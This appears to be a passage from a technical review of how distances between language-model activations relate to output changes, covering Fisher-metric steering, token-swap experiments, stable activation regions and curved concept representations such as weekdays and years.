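Take $G=\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$, $q=(1,1)$ and $\rho=1$. Using the identity in place of $G$ gives the step $v=(0.5,0.5)$, for which $\tfrac12 v^\top G v$ is 12.6. Using $G$ gives approximately $(0.01,0.99)$, which has the same effect on the concept but reduces that value to 0.5, because it barely moves in the sensitive direction. If $q$ were $(1,0)$, both methods would choose the same step and there would be no reduction. The reduction therefore depends on how $q$ lies relative to the eigenvectors of $G$ as well as on how uneven $G$ is.

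A steering vector can also differ greatly from the best one and work equally well. Suppose $G$ and $q$ both have no component in a third direction. Adding 3 in that direction to the best step leaves its effect and its length under $G$ unchanged, but the new step's cosine with the original is only about 0.3. Wang and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity to the best direction is the wrong test of a steering vector.

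Wang and colleagues tested the metric by steering the models towards third-person, "-ing" and past-tense verb forms. They compared FishBack with an otherwise identical method that used the identity instead of $G$, and had both raise the probability of the new form to the same level. They then measured the KL divergence over all tokens other than the verb forms.

Replacing $G$ with the identity raised this divergence by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2-small and, at the early and middle layers of the larger models, by 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. The version with $G$ did better in 80%, 70% and 87% of cases respectively. The comparisons include only cases where both versions reached their targets. In Qwen3-8B this leaves a selected group, because the identity version reached only 36% of its targets at the early layer and 23% at the middle layer. FishBack also disturbed the other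 tokens less than five existing steering methods did, by median factors of 1.4 to 6.5 in GPT-2-small and 1.8 to 3.6 in the larger models.

These gains are tiny compared with what the unevenness would allow. For a metric with condition number $\kappa$, the largest possible improvement over the identity is a factor of $(\kappa+1)^2/4\kappa$, which is about 25 in the example with $\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$ and would be more than ten million in GPT-2-small. One reason the gains are small is that FishBack always keeps a fixed share of its step along $q$ to make sure it reaches the target. Picozzi, who didn't fix this share and counted the change in the whole prediction, found much larger differences. For the same change in the target, steering without the metric accumulated 11 to 127 times as much KL divergence along the way as steering with it.

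FishBack no longer differed significantly from the identity version at the deepest layers tested in the larger models, layer 24 of Llama-3-8B and layer 27 of Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a more even metric. That fits Qwen3-8B, where the condition number falls by a factor of 40 between layers 6 and 27. It fits Llama-3-8B less well, because the condition number there is about 4,000 at both layer 16 and layer 24. Yet FishBack was significantly better in 10 of 18 comparisons with other methods, including the identity version, at layer 16 and in only one of 18 at layer 24. Effective rank doesn't explain the change either, since it is lower at layer 24.

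Another of their tests shows that the Jacobian is necessary. They used $H$ directly at the earlier layers, as if the layers in between did nothing. This disturbed the other tokens more than $G$ did at every layer of GPT-2-small and Qwen3-8B, by median factors from 1.35 to 3.56. In GPT-2-small, it also disturbed them more than the identity did at three of the four layers.

### A cheaper metric from the unembedding matrix

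The metric in *Curved Inference*, $U^\top U$ with $U$ as the unembedding matrix, avoids both the Jacobian and the current prediction, so one matrix serves for every layer and every text. Written as a sum over tokens, it is easy to compare with $H$:

$$U^\top U=\sum_v w_v w_v^\top,\qquad H=\sum_v p_v\,(w_v-\bar w)(w_v-\bar w)^\top.$$

$U^\top U$ counts an extremely unlikely token as much as a likely one, and it doesn't subtract the mean.

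Leaving out the mean makes $U^\top U$ change when we add the same vector $c$ to every unembedding row, although the probabilities stay the same. $H$ doesn't change, because $\bar w$ moves by $c$ too. Take two tokens with rows $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ and equal probabilities, and let $c=(0,10)$:

| Unembedding rows | $U^\top U$ | $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ |
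| $(1,10)$ and $(-1,10)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(2,200)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ |

Only steps in the first direction affect the prediction, both before and after the change. Before the change, $U^\top U$ correctly gives a step in the second direction a length of zero. Afterwards, it gives that step ten times the length of an equal step in the first direction.

This flaw is easy to fix by first subtracting the average row from every row. The repaired matrix equals the vocabulary size times the $H$ of a model that gives every token the same probability. It therefore describes complete uncertainty, whereas real predictions give most tokens almost no probability. It also lacks the Jacobian, which proved necessary in the tests of FishBack.

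Lengths under $U^\top U$ also depend on the overall scale of the residual stream, which can change without changing the outputs. This affects a comparison in *Curved Inference*, which reports an average path curvature about 2,000 times smaller in Gemma3-1b than in LLaMA3.2-3b and concludes that Gemma's path bends less. Curvature is measured per unit of length, so making every activation ten times as long makes the curvature ten times smaller. When the prompts became more emotional or urgent, the length of the path's steps changed by thousands of units in Gemma and by about ten in LLaMA. Much of the difference in curvature may therefore reflect the scale of the two models' activations. Comparisons between prompts within one model don't have this problem.

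## Do distances predict how the model's output will change?

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity poorly predict which of several similar-sized changes will affect the output most. The pullback Fisher metric ranks such changes much better, but only if we measure it along the whole path from one input to the other, which takes more computation than running the model on both. If we measure it only at the starting point, it often misses the effect of a realistic change, because the model's sensitivity can rise sharply partway along the path.

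### Rewording a customer's message

Cavanagh and colleagues ran the most direct test, using GPT-2-small and Qwen3-0.6B, a small chat model. They started with 200 invented messages to a bank's chatbot, ranging from routine requests ("What is my current account balance") to attempts to get into someone else's account. For each word in a message, they looked up the 40 tokens with the most similar vectors in the model's embedding table. They then made 50 versions of the message, each with one token swapped for one of these neighbours. A message and its 50 versions form 1,275 pairs, so the 200 messages give 255,000 pairs for each model.

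For every pair, they computed the symmetric KL divergence between the model's two next-token distributions, which is the average of the KL divergences in both directions. They then calculated the rank correlation between each distance and this divergence across the 1,275 pairs in each message, and averaged the correlations over the 200 messages.

| Distance between the two versions | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2-small |
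|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Cosine | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher metric at one of the two | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fisher metric averaged over both | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher metric integrated along the straight line between them | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The integrated length predicted output changes better than Euclidean distance on all 200 messages in both models. It was calculated with five segments per line. In a test on 40 of Qwen's messages, using ten segments raised the correlation from 0.83 to 0.87.

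For example, replacing "you" with "Vous" in the message "someone stole my card can you shut it down" made Qwen reply in French. That edit and its lowercase version, "vous", changed the prediction most, followed by "pueden" for "can" and "meine" for "my", which produced replies in Spanish and German. Euclidean distance ranked the two French edits 32nd and 44th out of 50, while the integrated length ranked them in the top two. Over all 50 edits of this message, the rank correlation with the change in prediction was −0.17 for Euclidean distance and 0.88 for the integrated length.

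### Why Euclidean distance scored so low

This test is hard for any measure that gives nearly the same value to every pair, as Euclidean distance did here. Every swap replaced a token with a close neighbour, so the distances between versions of a message had a standard deviation of only 15% of the mean in Qwen and 19% in GPT-2. The changes in output varied far more, and a pair at the 90th percentile had about three times the median change, measured by the square root of the divergence.

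The low scores therefore mean that Euclidean distance can't separate harmless edits from disruptive ones when the edits are about the same size. It might still distinguish a slight rewording from a completely different message. The test also excluded ordinary paraphrases, because Cavanagh and colleagues could only compare messages with the same number of tokens.

The narrow range is only part of the explanation, though. In GPT-2, Euclidean distance also systematically underestimated how disruptive function-word swaps were. On a scale from 0 for a message's mildest edit to 1 for its most disruptive, it gave these swaps an average rank of 0.30, the lowest of any kind of edit, when their true average was 0.55, the highest.

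All these distances compare the token vectors that enter the model, not activations from its middle layers. The vector for "my" is the same whatever words surround it, while an activation several layers later also carries information about the context. Separate experiments are needed to test whether distances between these later activations predict changes in the output better or worse.

### What the integrated length measures

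As we move along the straight line from one message to another, the model's prediction moves from one distribution to another. The integrated Fisher length is the length of the route the prediction takes. The square root of the KL divergence is nearly proportional to the length of the shortest route between those two distributions. For example, if two tokens go from equal probabilities to 90% and 10% without turning back, the route's length is 0.93, and the square root of twice the symmetric divergence is 0.94.

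So Cavanagh and colleagues were comparing the length of a route with the distance between its ends. The high correlations show that most predictions take a fairly direct route, and that adding up the local stretching accounts for most of the change in output. This is good evidence for the theory's account of the geometry. But the calculation already uses the model's response to the edited message, so it doesn't forecast that response.

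Using the integrated length doesn't save computation either, as Cavanagh and colleagues acknowledge. It needs six Jacobian–vector products per pair, while running the model once on the edited message shows exactly how the output changes.

### Predicting from the original message alone

A real forecast would rank the 50 possible edits using only the metric at the original message. In GPT-2 this worked somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.354 against 0.064 for Euclidean distance. On average, 1.39 of the five edits predicted to be most disruptive were among the actual top five, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. In Qwen, the metric was no better than Euclidean distance (0.218 against 0.214).

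Qwen's correlation of 0.218 is much lower than its 0.40 in the table, although both use the metric at only one message. This is probably because most pairs in the table consist of two edited messages, so the metric differs from pair to pair and can also reflect which edits have made the model more sensitive. Using the metric at the edited message instead of the original raises Qwen's correlation to 0.608, which fits this explanation. But anyone who can compute that metric can also run the edited message and measure the change in output directly.

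The metric computed at the original message does badly because swapping a token is a large step, and the model's sensitivity rises midway through it (about 1.6-fold in Qwen and fourfold in GPT-2). The metric doesn't capture this rise. It particularly underrates function-word swaps, giving them an average rank of about 0.4 in both models, when their true averages are 0.60 in Qwen and 0.55 in GPT-2.

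### Steps of equal length from an activation

Researchers can move an activation inside the network exactly the same Euclidean distance in different directions. If the effects on the output differ, Euclidean distance doesn't predict the difference.

Some of this work began with a puzzle about sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each one corresponds to a concept. The rebuilt activation always differs slightly from the original. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) confirmed an earlier finding that this error changes GPT-2-small's predictions much more than a change of the same length in a random direction does. The errors seemed to lie in directions that affect the model's predictions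 especially strongly.

Lee and Heimersheim suspected instead that the random steps were a poor comparison. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, and choosing a direction uniformly at random doesn't account for this. They generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, and used the difference between two of them as the direction of a step. These steps changed the predictions more than uniformly random steps did, and their effect was generally close to that of the autoencoder's errors, though the match varied by layer. GPT-2-small is evidently more sensitive to steps in the directions in which its activations vary a lot, so tests with uniformly random steps underestimate the effect of a typical difference between two real activations.

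Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in an earlier comparison. A step from activation $x$ towards activation $y$ goes in the direction $y-x$, so it removes some of $x$ as well as adding some of $y$. Steps that removed part of the original activation had a larger effect than equally long steps along the difference between two unrelated activations. When they avoided this removal, directions from real and artificial activations had almost the same effect.

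The choice of target seems to matter when a step replaces the original activation with another. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) measures how far an activation has to move toward a target before the output changes fastest. On average, it had to move about a quarter further when the target was a random activation than when it was a real one. An autoencoder's reconstruction of a real activation gave nearly the same result as the real activation.

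These experiments used long steps, but sensitivity also depends on direction for very small ones. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) computes the slope of GPT-2's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token) and finds it steeper along feature directions than along random ones. Lee and Heimersheim found that all their autoencoders' features had more effect than uniformly random directions, but only some had more effect than a more realistic baseline, directions matched to the covariance of real activations. Features from autoencoders that use fewer features at a time had larger effects.

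### How large the differences are

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) extended this work to newer models in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They turned activations towards a chosen direction while keeping their length fixed. Turns by the same angle are equal by both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, yet the KL divergence was up to about 70 times as large for the most sensitive directions as for the least sensitive ones. Since KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small step, this corresponds to about an eightfold difference in stretching.

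They also tested something that bears directly on the pullback metric. Suppose that a step of size $s_1$ in one direction is just enough to produce a certain effect, and that a step of size $s_2$ is enough in another direction. For mixed steps with components $a_1$ and $a_2$ that produce the same effect, they fitted the exponent $p$ in

$$\left(\frac{a_1}{s_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{a_2}{s_2}\right)^p=1.$$

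When $p=2$, this curve is an ellipse. The pullback metric at a single activation always gives an ellipse, because $\delta^\top G\delta$ is quadratic. When $p$ is larger, the curve bulges outwards, so a mixture has to be longer than the metric predicts.

For directions that stand for a concept, the median $p$ was 2.30 in Gemma-2-9B. Each of these directions is the average difference between the activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For random directions, $p$ was about 2. Concept directions also gave values above 2 in five other models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

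The departure from an ellipse is consistent but small. With $p=2.3$, an even mixture of two concept directions has to be about 5% longer than the ellipse predicts (a factor of $2^{1/2-1/2.3}$). The true figure may be higher, because the concept directions are only estimates and $p$ falls towards 2 as a direction moves away from the true feature. In a small artificial network whose features were known exactly, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, which would make the difference 12% to 15%. Even so, differences in sensitivity between directions are a much bigger problem for Euclidean distance than the departure from an ellipse.

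Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the result as a sign of error correction, in which later layers suppress small disturbances that don't line up with a feature. They accept that there are other explanations. For instance, activations might lie near a lower-dimensional surface, and later layers might move slightly displaced activations back to it.

A simpler cause of some unevenness is normalisation, which removes changes in an activation's length. Changing the length should therefore affect the output less than changing the direction. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that, in all ten models tested, changing the direction altered the model's continuation more often than changing the length did. It also cites experiments by Vardhan and Sai Teja on the Pythia models, in which changing the direction raised the loss substantially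 more than changing the length when both changes moved the activation the same Euclidean distance.

### Plateaus and boundaries

Even along a single line, equal steps can have very different effects. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differ only in their last token. They moved that token's activation after the first layer from its value in one prompt to its value in the other, and measured how far the final activation moved.

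One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". The output of Qwen2-0.5B stayed almost constant over the first part of the line between the two activations, changed sharply near the middle, and then stayed almost constant again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. When the prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost evenly along the line, which they take as a sign that both activations lie in the same region.

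They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books. The jump was steeper in larger models and after more training, while the output of untrained models changed almost evenly along the line. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. That exception may not be general, since Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B by turning activations.

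On a plateau, the metric at a single activation is misleading. If the output barely changes near $x$, the metric there is small in every direction the plateau extends, even if the boundary is close. This resembles the result for bank messages, where the Fisher metric was small at both ends and large in the middle.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped this pattern in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved activations along circles centred on the origin, which keeps their length constant, and computed how fast the activation a few layers later changed with the angle. This speed is the length of a small turn under the Euclidean pullback metric, per unit of angle.

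The speed was low around each real activation and high somewhere between two of them. Finlayson and colleagues call the low areas basins and the high areas barriers. Artificial activations with similar statistics also lay in basins, but usually had no barrier between them. A randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair 94% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the model. The speed at the activations themselves did not distinguish real from artificial ones, so a metric measured only at those points misses the difference.

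Finlayson and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the feed-forward layers, as does the earlier post *Activation plateaus*. To isolate these layers, they removed the preceding text in some experiments, which makes the setting less natural. The speed also describes a change a few layers later, which may not change the prediction.

Finlayson and colleagues linked the basins to predictions by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. Adding the same vector to every activation moves them all by the same distance, which takes some past the Chinese basin and leaves others short of it. They instead chose the strength separately for each activation, so that it landed where the speed was lowest. Compared with the best fixed strength, this reduced the share of predictions on web text that were clearly not Chinese from 8.2% to 6.6%, and raised the share that were Chinese from 74.8% to 77.9%.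 The gain is modest, but the method used only the shape of the basins to choose the strength.

A short distance across a boundary can therefore affect the output more than a long distance within a region. Activations that are further apart are presumably more likely to have a boundary between them, so distance should still be a rough guide, though it doesn't show where the boundary is.

### Layers that look unimportant

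The cosine score for layers is another distance people use to predict the effect of a change. Hinostroza and colleagues found that it correlates poorly with the change in accuracy when a layer is removed. They also ranked the 28 middle layers of each model by both measures, for each of ten tasks. The cosine score put a layer in the wrong place 93.8% of the time. This test is strict because it requires an exact match among 28 places, and a random ranking would be wrong 96.4% of the time. Still, the score is hardly better than chance by this test, and 53.6% of its placements were wrong by more than a small amount.

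To prove that a crucial layer can have an arbitrarily low score, Hinostroza and colleagues build a model by hand. In its simplest version, each activation has three numbers. The model answers "class 0" if the first number is larger than the second and "class 1" if it is smaller, and it ignores the third. There are three blocks, whose effects are as follows when the two constants in the construction are 1 and 100:

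| | Full model | Cosine score of the block | Without block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $(0,1,0)$ | – | $(0,1,0)$ |
| After block 1 | $(0,1,100)$ | 0.99 | $(0,1,100)$ |
| After block 2 | $(1,1,100)$ | 0.00005 | – |
| After block 3 | $(101,1,0)$ | 0.99 | $(0,1,0)$ |

Block 1 adds 100 to the third number, which never affects the answer. Block 2 adds 1 to the first number. This hardly changes the activation's direction because the 100 is so much larger, so the block's score is almost zero. Block 3 then multiplies the first number by 101 and removes the 100. The full model answers "class 0", but without block 2 the first number is still 0 when block 3 multiplies it, and the answer becomes "class 1". If "class 0" is always correct, removing block 2, which has the lowest score, reduces accuracy from 100% to zero.

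The pullback metric gets this example right. If we measure output by the two numbers that determine the answer, block 2's step has length 101, while block 1's step has length zero even though it moves the activations much farther. Real models are less extreme, but the example requires only that later layers amplify a small change and that the activations contain large components that don't matter for the task. Hinostroza and colleagues think both conditions can easily occur in trained models.

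In a test by Hinostroza and colleagues, choosing layers to remove by how much their removal changed the model's output worked no better than choosing them by cosine score. They removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B, choosing what to remove separately for each of eight benchmarks. The intact model had an average accuracy of 70.0%. Choosing by cosine score left 59.5%, and three methods that compared the model's output with and without each layer left 57.4% to 59.5%. Those three methods took nearly five hours per run on average, while the cosine score took about nine minutes. Choosing by the measured loss of accuracy left 67.5%.

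A large change in the output isn't necessarily harmful. Removing block 23 from Mistral, for example, raised its accuracy by about 25% on a set of mathematical problems and lowered it by about 6% on a set of programming tasks. Even a perfect measure of behavioural distance would show only how much the predictions had changed, not whether they had become worse.

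## Do distances recover the known structure of a concept?

We can test distances between activations against a concept's known structure without relying on the model's output, since Monday is two days from Wednesday whatever the model predicts. Straight-line distances often get the order of values such as days roughly right but not the proportions, because the activations tend to lie on a curve. Distances along the curve match the known structure much better, although some of the evidence for this is weaker than the reported correlations suggest.

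### Straight lines across a curve

Suppose a model stores the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1. The straight line between two days $k$ days apart has length $2\sin(\pi k/7)$, and the path along the circle has length $2\pi k/7$.

| Days apart | Straight line | Along the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 2.69 |

Both measures put the pairs in the right order. But in a straight line, days that are three apart are only 2.25 times as far from each other as neighbouring days, because the line cuts across the circle. Correlation coefficients are a poor way to detect this, because the rank correlation between the straight-line distance separating two days and the number of days between them is 1, and the linear correlation is 0.99.

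The order can fail too if a curve folds back towards its start, as with the decades stored around three-quarters of a circle.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found a fold like this in a small video model. The model predicts the next frame of a simulation in which a car must build up speed to escape a valley. Its activations for a car at the left-hand wall are close to those for a car at the goal, on the right. Distances along a curve of position estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the activation curve, but only 0.06 with straight-line distances between activations. The researchers calculated the position estimates from the activations themselves, so the 0.99 is not independent evidence. The 0.06 still shows that straight-line distances can be badly misleading when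 the activation curve folds.

The curves in language models' activations also bend into extra dimensions. Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral 7B's activations for weekdays and months in three dimensions and found that what look like circles in two dimensions weave through the third. They suggest that this bending makes information easier to use. Later layers start by taking weighted sums of an activation's entries. If the years 1900 to 1999 lay on a straight line, every such sum would rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant. If they lie on an arc, a sum can peak in the 1950s.

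### From small steps to whole paths

Modell and colleagues offer a theory of how a bent curve can still preserve concept distance. They make two hypotheses about how a model represents a concept whose values $z$ have a known distance $d$ between them.

One assumption is that each value has its own direction $\phi(z)$, a vector of length one, and that these directions change continuously with the value. The activations then form the same kind of shape as the concept, such as a loop for the days of the year or an unbroken line for the years of a century. The shape doesn't determine the distances, because the part of the loop for January can be much longer than the part for July.

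The other hypothesis is that, for values closer together than some limit, cosine similarity depends only on the distance between them:

$$\cos\big(\phi(z),\phi(z')\big)=g(d^2).$$

Here $g$ is a smooth function with $g(0) = 1$ and $g'(0) < 0$, so it falls as $d$ grows from zero. The theory requires no other assumptions about $g$.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors for two nearby values. Since both have length one,

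$$\|a-b\|^2=2-2\cos\theta=2\big(g(0)-g(d^2)\big)\approx-2g'(0)\,d^2.$$

Taking the square root gives $\|a-b\|\approx\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;d$, so small Euclidean distances are proportional to small concept distances. To get from small steps to a whole path of length $L$, we cut it into $n$ equal steps and add them up. The error in each step is at most of the order of $(L/n)^2$, so the total error is of the order of $L^2/n$ and vanishes as $n$ grows. This proves the theorem:

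$$\text{length along the activations}=\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\times\text{length in the concept}.$$

The weekly circle is an easy check. The cosine between two weekdays $d$ days apart is $\cos(2\pi d/7)\approx1-\tfrac12(2\pi/7)^2d^2$, so the constant is $2\pi/7$, or 0.90 per day. This constant matches the distances along the circle in the table.

The theorem assumes much of what we want to know. If cosine similarity reflects concept distance over short ranges, and does so in the same way everywhere, then adding up the short distances must give the right total. The theorem does explain how distances along a curve can be right when long straight-line distances are wrong. But we need experiments to tell whether cosine similarity is right even over short ranges.

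### Years, dates and colours

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on years, dates and colours. For the years 1900 to 1999, they took activations from layer 7 of GPT-2-small and used a sparse autoencoder to isolate the features for years. For dates and colours, they used vectors from an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single vector. To estimate distances along each curve, they linked every vector to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route over the links.

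The years were in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99 between year and position. But the same number of years spanned a longer distance along the curve when the years were more recent.

The researchers then replaced the calendar scale with $\log(2019-\text{year})$, using 2019 because OpenAI released GPT-2 that year. On this scale, 1998 and 1999 are almost six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. Logarithmic distances had a linear correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. But even if the activations followed the logarithmic scale perfectly, their distances would still have a correlation of about 0.93 with calendar distances. The bend in the scatter plot is therefore better evidence against the calendar scale than a correlation coefficient.

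For dates, the ordinary distance around the calendar closely matched distance along the curve of activations, with a correlation of 0.97. Cosine similarity did not match calendar distance for dates far apart, which the theory allows. The evidence was weaker for colours, which were arranged by hue around a colour wheel.

The researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the calendar scale had failed, so we should be careful about how much we read into its fit. We can always find a scale that fits a one-dimensional curve perfectly, by labelling each point with its distance along the curve. A good fit is therefore informative only if the scale is simple or someone predicted it beforehand. The formula here is simple, but the choice of 2019 is not well tested, since 2015 or 2025 would give nearly the same distances.

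Li and colleagues, cited in *Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026), asked language models to rate how similar pairs of years are. The ratings also followed a logarithmic scale centred on a reference year, which is independent evidence for the logarithm.

The dates and colours also required selecting dimensions. Modell and colleagues kept only the first few principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. Many of the discarded components also had clear structure. Their best explanation is that similarity in meaning between dates involves much more than how far apart they fall in the year. The full distance may also reflect, for example, which dates are holidays. So even when part of an activation reproduces a concept's structure, the ordinary distances between whole activations can be very different from the distances in that structure.

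### Comparing several shapes on new data

One way to avoid choosing a scale after the fact is to compare many candidates on data not used to fit them. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) did this with seven distance functions, including a line, a logarithmic line, a circle and a set of separate clusters. For each candidate, they fitted a matrix $W$ that reduces each activation to three numbers, so that the distances $\|W(x_i-x_j)\|$ match the candidate's distances as closely as possible. They then measured the mismatch on held-out activations.

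Their prompts describe three people's actions and ask a question, such as who took a bus first. Across the model families they tested, a circle fitted calendar dates best and a logarithmic line fitted durations best. They warn that the logarithmic fit may be a result of the durations they chose, which were spaced roughly logarithmically. Their main circular candidate measures distance straight across the circle, so a good fit means that the dates lie on a circle, but not that the straight-line distance between two dates is proportional to the number of days between them.

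The shape also depended on the question. When the question was who was born in spring, the activations at the end of the prompt formed clusters instead of a circle. That makes sense, because 1 March and 31 May are both in spring, so the difference between them doesn't affect the answer. There may therefore be no single concept distance for a model to reproduce, since the relevant distance between two birthdays depends on the question.

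The three numbers affect the models' answers. Adding noise in the directions that $W$ selects reduced accuracy, even with only two directions, while the same noise in fewer than 100 random directions had no detectable effect. The ranking of shapes is less certain, because several often fitted almost equally well. Tiblias and colleagues needed hundreds of resampled comparisons to separate them, and they suggest that a model may use more than one shape for the same concept.

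### Comparing activations with outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances between activations with distances between outputs, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. They took the activation at the last token of each prompt in layer 28, near the end of the network.

To build a curve, they averaged the activations of all prompts with the same correct answer. The average for Friday, for example, includes questions about four days after Monday and two days after Wednesday. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components and fitted a smooth curve, called a spline, through the averages. They measured distance along the curve by adding up many short Euclidean steps.

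They treated the outputs in a similar way. From each next-token distribution they kept the probabilities of the possible answers, such as the seven weekdays, and put the rest into one category called "other". They averaged these distributions for each answer, fitted a curve through the averages, and measured short steps by the Hellinger distance,

$$d_H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left\|\sqrt p-\sqrt q\right\|.$$

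This is the Euclidean distance between the square roots of the probabilities, scaled so that two distributions with nothing in common are 1 apart.

They also tested two structures that the model couldn't have learned in training. They assigned ordinary words such as "film" and "rain" to the positions on a 5×5 grid or a 9×9 cylinder. They then gave the model a list of 2,048 words from a random walk between neighbouring positions, and the model learned from the list which words were neighbours. They fitted surfaces instead of curves to these activations and outputs.

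| Concept | Correlation with distance along the outputs: along the activation curve or surface | Correlation with distance along the outputs: straight line between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |
| Grid | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Cylinder | 0.99 | 0.81 |

If the activations and outputs both formed perfect circles, the straight-line correlation would be about 0.98. The actual correlations were much lower, at 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months, so the real loops must bend in more complicated ways or have uneven spacing. Straight lines did fairly well on the grid, whose activations form a gently curved surface, roughly half a sphere. Straight lines distort such a surface less than they distort a tightly wound curve.

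### How much the correlations prove

The correlations of 0.999 for letters and ages are less impressive than they look, because the researchers supplied the order of the values when they fitted the curves. If a model's activations for the 24 letters from C to Z were all at right angles to each other and had length one, every pair would be 1.41 apart, so the distances would not reflect alphabetical order. But a curve drawn through the activations in alphabetical order would still get longer with every letter, as would a curve drawn through the corresponding outputs in the same order, so the two lengths would correlate almost perfectly.

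The straight-line correlation for ages is only 0.36, but it is better evidence that the model's activations reflect the order of ages, because it would be zero if all the averages were equally far apart. The loops for weekdays and months are also more convincing, because the researchers took the order around each loop from the first two principal components rather than from the calendar.

In the weekday comparison, 84 of the 91 points are interpolated and don't come directly from the model. Wurgaft and colleagues filled the gaps between seven averages by adding four points on the fitted curve for each of the 21 pairs of days.

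Averaging hides another source of distance. In a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers grouped the weekday questions by the number of days to add. Activations for small and large numbers formed separate circles, stacked into a curved cylinder, and the model was less certain of its answers when the numbers were larger. So two activations for "Friday" can be some distance apart because the model is more certain in one case than in the other.

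The test also depends on simple questions whose answers are the concept values themselves. Wurgaft and colleagues note that concepts such as flattery or persuasion would affect the output less obviously and over many tokens. The results don't show how well single activations with all their dimensions would recover a concept's structure.

### Steering along the curve

Correlations compare existing activations. Wurgaft and colleagues also tested the points between them. They replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points on a path, such as one from Monday to Thursday, and compared paths along the fitted curve with straight ones.

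Along the curve, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. Along the straight line, it tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours, which the researchers call teleportation. Near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any weekday. The same can happen in the final layer. At the midpoint between the activations for contexts that favour "Paris" and "Berlin", the most likely token was "the". The midpoint of a straight line between two activations therefore need not represent the value halfway between their concepts.

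To measure this, the researchers computed the distance from each output along the path to the nearest point on the curve of natural outputs. They call the sum of these distances the path's energy.

| Concept | Energy along the curve | Energy along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curve had an advantage in this test because it passes through the average activation for every value in between, so its outputs at those points are likely to be close to natural ones. Some of the difference in energy may also come from how much of the activation each method replaced. Steering along the curve replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the original activation, while steering along the line replaced the whole activation with a mixture of two averages.

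The researchers then ran the test in reverse. They took a path along the curve of natural outputs and searched for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. The search started from the straight line, and nothing forced it towards the activation curve, but the activations it found were still closer to that curve than the straight line was.

They express the closeness as an $R^2$, which is 1 if the path they found lies exactly on the activation curve. Their path scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, while the straight line scored 0.42, 0.32, 0.23 and 0.24 respectively. The two paths are therefore similar but far from identical. An $R^2$ of 0.77 leaves a typical gap of about half the spread of the path, since $\sqrt{1-0.77}\approx0.48$, and for ages the gap is about 73% of the spread. The $R^2$ also leaves out any deviation in directions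 where the activation curve hardly extends.

### Two views of a small step

Researchers disagree about whether Euclidean distance is reliable even over short steps. Those who measure along a curve add up short Euclidean steps, so they reject Euclidean distance only for long ones. On the pullback view, even the short steps are unreliable. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) objects that Euclidean distance gives equal weight to all 4,096 directions in Llama's residual stream, although most of them barely affect its behaviour. In FishBack's steering tests, replacing the pullback metric with the identity disturbed other tokens more, which supports the objection.

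Wurgaft and colleagues write both views as metrics. For steering along natural activations, they use a density metric,

$$G_E(h)=\frac{1}{\alpha\,\rho(h)+\beta}\,I,$$

where $\rho(h)$ is high where natural activations are common and low where they are rare, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. At any given activation, this metric multiplies steps in all directions by the same factor. It therefore agrees with Euclidean distance about which of two small steps from that activation is longer.

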